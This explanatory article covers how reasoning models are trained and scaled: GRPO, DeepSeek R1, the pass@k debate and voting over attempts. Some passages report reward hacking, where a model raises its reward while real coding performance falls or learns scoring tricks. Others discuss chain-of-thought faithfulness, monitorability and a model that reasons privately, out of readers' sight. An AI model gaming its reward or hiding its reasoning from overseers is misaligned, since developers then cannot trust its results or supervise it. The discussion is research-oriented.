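# The shift from chat models to reasoning models

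## What a chat model does and what a reasoning model adds

A chat model is a language model tuned to reply to the user directly, with little or no working first. A reasoning model is a newer kind, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, meaning intermediate text that works towards an answer. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the developer adjusts it towards those that receive more reward. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its successor, o3 (April 2025), could also search the web and run code while reasoning. By late 2026 the leading models all reason before answering, by default or on request. The change affects how accurate their answers are, how far people trust them, and whether anyone can supervise a model by reading its working.

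### One token at a time

Chat models and reasoning models generate text in the same way. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software around the network picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

The model learns to predict text during pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous collection of text and, at each point, adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token a little more probable. Predicting well requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of knowledge about how arguments and calculations work. But after pretraining alone, the network only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions,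 because the collection also includes exam papers, where one question often follows another.

Human feedback turns this network into an assistant. Typically, the developer first trains it on example conversations. People then compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and those predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), credits this method with a key part in the early assistants. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model when o1 appeared, was a chat model trained this way. It often wrote a few lines of working on a mathematics question without being told to, so it differed from o1 partly in degree. But the people comparing replies mostly judged the finished answer, which does little to train a model to work at length before answering.

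### Why a direct answer gets so little computation

Each run sends the text once through a fixed stack of L layers. The first token of the reply comes out after those L layers, whether the user asked for the capital of France or the solution to a hard equation. A longer question takes more computation because the network has more earlier tokens to process, but a harder question of the same length gets no extra computation.

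A logic puzzle in Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* shows why this matters. Alice, Bob and Carol each have a house, one red, one green and one blue. Alice's is not red, Bob's is not green, and Carol's is neither red nor green.

A direct answer might begin "Alice lives in the", and the next token has to be a colour. Alice's clue allows either green or blue, but Carol must have the blue house, so Alice's is green. The network has to work out Carol's house and then Alice's in a single run, without writing anything down.

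A model that writes out its working can take the people in a better order. Carol cannot have red or green, so she has blue. Alice does not have red, and blue is taken, so she has green. That leaves red for Bob. Each sentence requires one small inference, and by the time the model reaches Alice, it can read what it wrote about Carol.

Any recent model can solve a puzzle this small in one go. But adding people and clues increases the number of silent steps required, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

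In the standard design, each layer can use the network's internal results for earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. A conclusion that forms in the top layer can therefore return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. If a model with L layers writes T tokens of working, it can do roughly T × L layers of computation in sequence before the answer starts, compared with L for a direct answer. In Google's sample output for its puzzle, the model uses 297 tokens for thinking and 171 for the visible reply. If the model had 100 layers (a round number for illustration), the thinking would allow about 30,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 100.

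According to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra departs from the fixed stack by using "recurrent depth", a technique in which a network can repeat some of its layers before it writes anything. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) contrasts this with the usual practice of keeping track of ideas in an English scratchpad. A model built this way can add depth without writing more text.

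Written working carries mistakes forward as readily as facts. If the first line wrongly puts Carol in the green house, everything after it rests on that error. Written working also doesn't help with questions that have no steps to write. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, the OpenAI researchers contrast a Sudoku, where more thinking time helps, with recalling the capital of Bhutan, where it doesn't.

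### Effort, tools and scores

Inference compute, also called "test-time compute", is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A reasoning model uses much of it to generate text that users do not see in full. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, this text can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, and OpenAI charges for it at the same rate as visible output.

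Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", though many models accept only some of these. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked GPT-6.2 Astra for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle at the top three levels. The drawings cost about 12, 18 and 89 cents. At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, the cheapest used roughly 2,900 tokens and the most expensive 22,000. All three showed a recognisable pelican on a bicycle, though the most expensive had better feathers.

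A tool call is a request by the model to an outside program, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The model writes the request in a set format, the surrounding application runs the program and returns the result, and the model reads the result and continues. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that the newest models can work on other parts of the task while the application runs the program. The model processes a search result as more text to build on, much like a line of its own reasoning.

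Test scores depend on how many tries a model gets. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly with one attempt each. Two tests appear often in the evidence on reasoning models. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a fifteen-problem competition for top US high-school students. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require expert knowledge.

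OpenAI's launch post for o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the model solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME papers (11.1 out of 15) with one answer per problem, a measure called pass@1. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI drew 64 answers to each problem and kept the most common one. Scores for two models are therefore comparable only if both were measured with the same number of answers per problem and the same method of choosing among them.

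A score of this kind also doesn't measure how a model responds when it lacks the answer. The model may hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement as fact, or abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer when its confidence is low. Most tests score abstention the same as a wrong answer. Users have calibrated trust if they rely more on answers that are more likely to be right.

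The faithfulness of a chain of thought is the degree to which it states what actually influenced the answer. Monitorability is a broader property, the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs together.

### From a prompting trick to the default

Language models wrote out their working before reasoning models existed, but at first users had to ask for it. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes forerunners such as "scratchpads", intermediate computations that researchers had models write out, mostly for problems about computer programs. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) generalized the idea. Until then, people showed a model how to do a task by putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt. The Google team added the working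 between each question and its answer. In one sample question, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The prompt includes the steps as well as the answer: two cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11.

With only eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that was specially trained for the task and had a second model checking its answers. Nobody had retrained PaLM, so the ability must already have been in the network after pretraining, though Wei and colleagues found that it emerged only in sufficiently large models. Other researchers soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without any examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts.

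A prompt can make a model produce something that looks like a worked solution, but it cannot improve the model's skill at working through problems. People also tend to publish solutions without the false starts, so a model that imitates them gets few examples of noticing an error halfway through and going back. The obvious next step was to train the chain of thought itself.

OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023, in an internal project called "RLSlow". Pachocki writes that the results gave the team confidence that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. He remembers spending that night at the office, trying to take in the prospect of machines smarter than people. He wrote the essay three years later and gives no figures, so it is better evidence of when OpenAI committed to the method than of how well the method worked at the time.

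OpenAI released an early version of the resulting model, o1, as o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Reinforcement learning of this kind is easiest with a verifiable reward, which can be set automatically by checking an answer against a known one or running a software test. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in training to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. This partly addresses the problem with Carol and the green house, because the model can now catch the mistake in its chain of thought.

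In blind comparisons with GPT-4o, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that were mainly about language. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison disliked the term "reasoning" because it has no robust definition for language models, though he accepted that it was adequate here.

Rivals followed within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Stanford's lecture slides *RL for LLMs Reasoning* (2026) note that a sister model, R1-Zero, grew more accurate and wrote longer responses as training went on. Anthropic added an extended thinking mode to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and in March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also thinks before it answers.

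On April 16, 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. Both could make a series of tool calls while reasoning. For example, o3 could answer a question about how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's by looking up utility data, writing code for a forecast, drawing a graph and explaining the result. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to merge its reasoning models with its conversational GPT models.

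OpenAI carried out that plan with GPT-5 in August 2025. It put a quick "Instant" version and a "Thinking" version under one name, and ChatGPT could choose between them automatically. The move towards reasoning by default was uneven, however. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, shows that GPT-5.1's reasoning effort defaulted to "none", whereas earlier reasoning models defaulted to "medium" and did not offer "none".

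The models that first made the contrast familiar are no longer available in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5 in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reported that o3's last day would be August 26, 2026, and OpenAI has since added a notice to the o3 launch post that the model is no longer available in ChatGPT.

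Most of their successors reason unless someone turns reasoning off, and several don't allow that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents its two newest models, from November 2026, as one for the hardest projects and one for everyday work. Even the everyday model rejects the setting "none". Developers can't disable thinking in Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. However, the model decides when to think and how much. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* notes that Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort.

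| Model | Reasoning, as developers find it in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | On; no "none" setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | On at medium effort; developers can choose "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | On at high effort; the model decides when to think |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On at medium effort; the model decides when to think |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | On at medium effort; "low" is the lowest setting |
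| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off unless developers turn it on |

For a model like GPT-6.1 Terra, "chat model" and "reasoning model" describe two ways of running the same network. Pachocki reports that better pretraining has also made OpenAI's models much smarter when they answer without any written reasoning. A comparison between GPT-4o and a reasoning model of 2026 therefore mixes the effect of longer thinking with two years of other progress. Changing only the reasoning effort of a single model isolates that effect more cleanly.

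## How models are trained to reason at length

OpenAI has not published the method it used to train o1. Its launch post describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but doesn't specify the algorithm, reward or training data. A graph in the post shows o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek described its method for R1 in far more detail, first in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. The later version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), added a long supplement. o1 probably also learned from problems with checkable answers, since it improved so much in mathematics and programming, where such problems are plentiful. But that is an inference, and OpenAI has not said whether it scores attempts the way DeepSeek does.

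### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network that had only been through pretraining. It used reinforcement learning alone, without first giving the model worked solutions to imitate. In a short template, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers, but gave no advice on how to reason.

Each training step uses 32 questions. The model attempts each question 16 times, and the attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. A program gives each of the 512 attempts a verifiable reward, which for a mathematics problem is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Each attempt also gets a format reward, with the same weight, based on whether the model put its reasoning between the right markers.

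According to the supplement, the questions included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

To turn rewards into an update, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto algorithm for training with verifiable rewards. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's "advantage", A:

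A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them reach the right answer. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (If all eight are properly formatted, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.)

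The training software then adjusts the network's parameters to make the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. For each attempt, it divides the probability that the updated model would write it by the probability under the model that did write it, then multiplies this ratio by A. It adjusts the parameters to increase the average of these products. Clipping removes any further gain once a ratio has moved past a set limit. A penalty also helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

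A correct attempt counts for more when correct attempts are rare. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Every token in an attempt is assigned the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake and its later correction, the update makes both more probable, because the program checked only the final answer.

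Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm common in training on human feedback, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. According to the supplement, this prediction is especially hard with long reasoning because the model may later reverse what it has written. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO is preferable mainly because it needs less compute and is more convenient.

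R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It took 512 GPUs roughly 198 hours. DeepSeek estimates this cost $202,000, assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour. The estimate excludes the cost of the base model.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores 37.8%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

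The model's responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. This is probably because attempts that include a second approach or a check are somewhat more often correct, so they more often get a positive advantage. DeepSeek initially capped responses at 32,768 tokens. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the cap at step 8,200.

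The model began to check its work and backtrack. In one example from partway through training, it has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets an awkward fourth-degree equation, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the start. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", which became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. These seem to be raw counts, though, so longer responses alone would raise them. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit.

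"Without worked examples" also needs qualification, because V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from o1, DeepSeek ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, which did not exist when the base model was released, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So a model can learn to reason this way without being trained on a reasoning model's output, at least up to a modest level.

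Reinforcement learning needs a good base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they got longer. DeepSeek concludes that size matters, but Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, so specialised pretraining can apparently make up for some of the disadvantage of a smaller size.

### Making the reasoning readable

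R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. The reward didn't discourage this, because the program checked only the answer and the markers. V3-Base had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, so R1-Zero could write in either language.

DeepSeek fixed the problem in R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the text of chosen examples, much as it does in pretraining.

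R1's training began with a few thousand examples. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. Another model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users like it, but concedes in the supplement that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

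Reinforcement learning followed, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought written in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

DeepSeek then used the improved model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. It followed this with a second round of reinforcement learning that combined general requests with problems whose answers could be checked.

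Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage, with the results shown below. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a grader model prefers the tested model's answers to a reference model's. All figures are percentages.

| Version | What the stage added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
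| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | A few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training on the readable examples lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points. Later stages reversed that drop but never fully restored its GPQA Diamond score. They mostly made the model usable for conversation.

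### New ability or better reliability

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that V3-Base couldn't, or it may have learned to solve consistently the problems that V3-Base already solved occasionally. A pass@1 score can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when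 each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256, the chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, is 92%. Training then raises the single-attempt chance to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

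Base models given hundreds of attempts may just be guessing, so Yue and colleagues checked their reasoning by hand. Among the hardest questions the base model had solved, they found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 in GSM8K, the school-level collection, and five of six in AIME. These are small samples, and Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) interpret the pass@k results differently, arguing that training with verifiable rewards promotes correct reasoning as well as correct answers. If so, some of the base models' correct answers are weaker evidence of reasoning ability than they appear.

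Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already considered the trained models' solutions fairly probable, though they tested this on only two AIME problems. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained models can solve. In contrast, a smaller model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation) surpassed its own base model at every k. DeepSeek also got better results from distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after its own reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6%.

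GRPO's formula suggests why there might be a limit. If the model never solves a problem, every attempt at it gets an advantage of zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require a new approach provide no signal. To remedy this, it proposes a curriculum, which means choosing and ordering the training problems.

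One reply to Yue and colleagues was that researchers had stopped training too early. The chipmaker NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning for much longer in its ProRL project. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite ProRL as evidence that training can help a model solve problems on which the base model does poorly, in particular puzzles with letters laid out on a grid. However, NVIDIA reports in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. Its next method increases the number of attempts at each problem.

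Sun and colleagues provide the clearer counterexample. They took puzzles from an old Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions, so the base model could not have seen it in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at every problem. Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the formula predicts.

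They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family of problems. In related experiments on other programming problems, trained models coped with harder versions and with combinations of skills they had practised separately, but they still struggled when a problem required a different kind of solution.

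In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, a task in which they could inspect every step. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The network had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on the hard problems.

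With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It first got better at the basic rules, then learned to combine them, going straight from "bae" to "a". Nobody had shown it these shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. A similar experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits and had the same outcome.

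*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new ability by strengthening sub-skills. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, so in practice it can't solve the problem. At 95% per step, it succeeds on 36% of attempts, and anyone testing it would say it had learned to solve a new problem, though it has only become more reliable at each step.

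Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by changing only a small share of its token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

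The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that one word recovered 35% of the gain from training, presumably because text that opens this way tends to continue with careful reasoning. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so accuracy doesn't have to come with the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed. But the hybrid ran the trained model at every token, and most of the skill may lie in choosing where to intervene and with what, so the 4% figure doesn't mean that training taught the model very little.

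The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. When a model is trained in the ordinary way on problems it already solves some of the time, it mainly becomes more reliable, and the range of problems it can solve at all may narrow. Training that makes harder problems approachable, through partial credit or combinations of simpler steps, can produce procedures that the base model would almost never find. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading companies train much larger models and publish no comparisons of this kind, so the results don't establish how far training can extend the abilities of the models people use.

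### Subjects without an automatic check

Most requests to a model have no reference answer to check the response against. Developers extend the training to these requests in several ways, each of which replaces some of the automatic checking with another model's judgement.

The smallest change is to let a model compare an answer with a known correct one. A program that matches text may reject "about two thirds" when the key has "0.67", but a language model can recognise that they agree. DeepSeek used V3 as a judge this way to select some of R1's fine-tuning examples. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes General-Reasoner, which used model-verified questions from many subjects to extend training beyond mathematics. DeepSeek found such judging robust for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but less suitable for long writing, which has no single correct text to compare with.

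For open-ended requests, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user when to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A grader model checks each criterion, and an answer that meets only the first two gets 8 of 10 points, a score of 0.8. GRPO requires only a score for each attempt, so the rest of the training step stays the same. If four attempts score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

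A reward model gives each answer a single overall score. DeepSeek built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. Its V3 model compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek told V3 to write its own answer before judging, then consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner, and kept winners and losers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers.

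One reward model used to train R1 scored only its final summary, while a second, for safety, scored the reasoning as well. To keep o1's reasoning useful for monitoring, OpenAI did not train its chain of thought to follow policy rules or user preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that DeepSeek could safely introduce preference rewards only after earlier training stages had established the model's reasoning. Even then, DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round.

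The same scheme can train models to use tools, because a program can check the result of an attempt that includes searches or code. R1 could not use tools, but Guo and colleagues expected that it would not be hard to build a training environment for tool use.

### When the check is wrong

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns the reward more common, whether or not it is what the developer wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. DeepSeek saw a clear case with its helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the performance of the model being trained fell on Codeforces, a programming competition site. This is why DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps and used none for mathematics, code and logic.

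An automatic check is harder to exploit, but it can still reward a bad method. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will get about two of eight attempts right, and each lucky guess receives the same +1.73 as a sound solution. The effect of lucky guesses averages out over many questions, but training will strengthen a trick that beats chance, such as picking the longest option.

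Tests for code have similar gaps, since a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. DeepSeek needed tests for thousands of competition problems, so it had a model write candidate tests. It discarded any that known correct programs failed, then chose from the rest tests that known incorrect programs also failed.

Comparing attempts within a group, as GRPO does, gives some protection against invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts. Some of those attempts contained invalid rewrites that happened to do no harm, and the model learned to copy them along with the valid steps. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so if an invalid rewrite was more common in failures than in successes, the update made it rarer. The network trained with GRPO made far fewer invalid rewrites as a result. This works only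 if a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, because GRPO reinforces steps that usually lead to a right one.

As an alternative, DeepSeek tried a "process reward model", which scores each intermediate step, but abandoned it. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether they are correct is even harder. People can't label enough examples, and a model that judges the steps becomes another target for reward hacking.

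Most training therefore still rewards the answer without checking the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests how this affects the reasoning, using two measures. The first is how much the model's answer changes when its chain of thought is cut short at various points. The second is how well another model can predict the answer from the reasoning. A chain of thought can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It may be easy to follow but have no influence on the answer, or it may determine the answer but leave out steps that a reader would need. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning influences the answer or that a reader can follow it.

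## How more thinking time becomes accuracy

Training teaches a model to use a long chain of thought, but someone still has to decide how much inference compute to use on each question. The model can use more compute by writing one longer chain of thought, or by attempting the question many times and having a program combine the attempts into one answer. OpenAI used both methods to get o1's best mathematics score.

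### One longer chain

The o1 launch post includes a graph of the model's pass@1 on AIME against the compute it used to answer. OpenAI doesn't state the amounts, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. On this scale, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here a is the accuracy at one unit of compute, and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase.

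Suppose that a one-cent answer is right 40% of the time and that b, the gain from each tenfold increase in spending, is 20 percentage points. A ten-cent answer is then right 60% of the time and a one-dollar answer 80%. The first 20-point gain costs an extra 9 cents, and the second costs another 90 cents. One more cent adds only about a seventh as much accuracy to a ten-cent answer as to a one-cent answer.

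OpenAI doesn't explain why the relationship has this shape. One possible reason is that some problems take far more work than others. If as many problems need 1,000 to 10,000 tokens as need 10,000 to 100,000, each tenfold increase makes the same number of additional problems solvable. The line has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. It also shows an average over a whole test. On a single question, extra thinking may not help until the model finds the right approach.

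For o3, OpenAI increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another factor of about ten and still saw clear gains. It also reports that o3 did better than o1 in ChatGPT at the same cost and delay. So a newer model can reach a given accuracy at lower cost, even though making any one model more accurate through longer thinking remains expensive. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since o3 may have differed from o1 in other ways.

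### Many chains and a vote

The simplest way to combine several attempts is to take the most common answer. A program sends the model the same question many times and compares only the final answers. This raised o1's AIME score from 74% with one attempt to 83% with 64.

Consider a question with two possible answers, which a model gets right with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is

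10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three attempts are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. With p = 0.6, the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68, so taking a vote over five attempts raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. With p = 0.4, the sum is 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

As the number of attempts grows, majority voting more reliably picks the answer the model tends to give, whether that answer is right or wrong. With 101 attempts, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, and about 2% of the time if that chance is 40%.

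When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts often give different answers. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts will nearly always pick the right one. But voting does little for a model that is almost always wrong. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

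The benefit also depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model averages 60% on two tests made up of two-answer questions. On the first test, it has a 60% chance of getting each question right, so a majority vote over many attempts would give it a nearly perfect score. On the second, it always gets the same six questions in ten right and the other four wrong, so a vote of any size would leave its score at 60%.

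o1's results on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, look more like the second case. According to the appendix to OpenAI's launch post, voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and lowered its score on the biology questions from 69.2% to 68.4%. The same procedure raised o1-preview's overall score from 73.3% to 78.3%, so the weaker model caught up. Presumably, when o1 got a question wrong, it tended to choose the same wrong option each time. That would happen if it lacked a fact or misunderstood a concept, since every attempt comes from the same network. Agreement among attempts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who learned the subject separately.

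### Choosing the best attempt

When only a few attempts reach the correct answer, a vote will miss it, but a good selector can still find it by judging each attempt on its merits. The selector's accuracy can't exceed the chance that at least one attempt is right. For five independent attempts, each with probability p of being right, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, because (1 − p)⁵ is the chance that all five are wrong.

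| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of five is right | At least one of five is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
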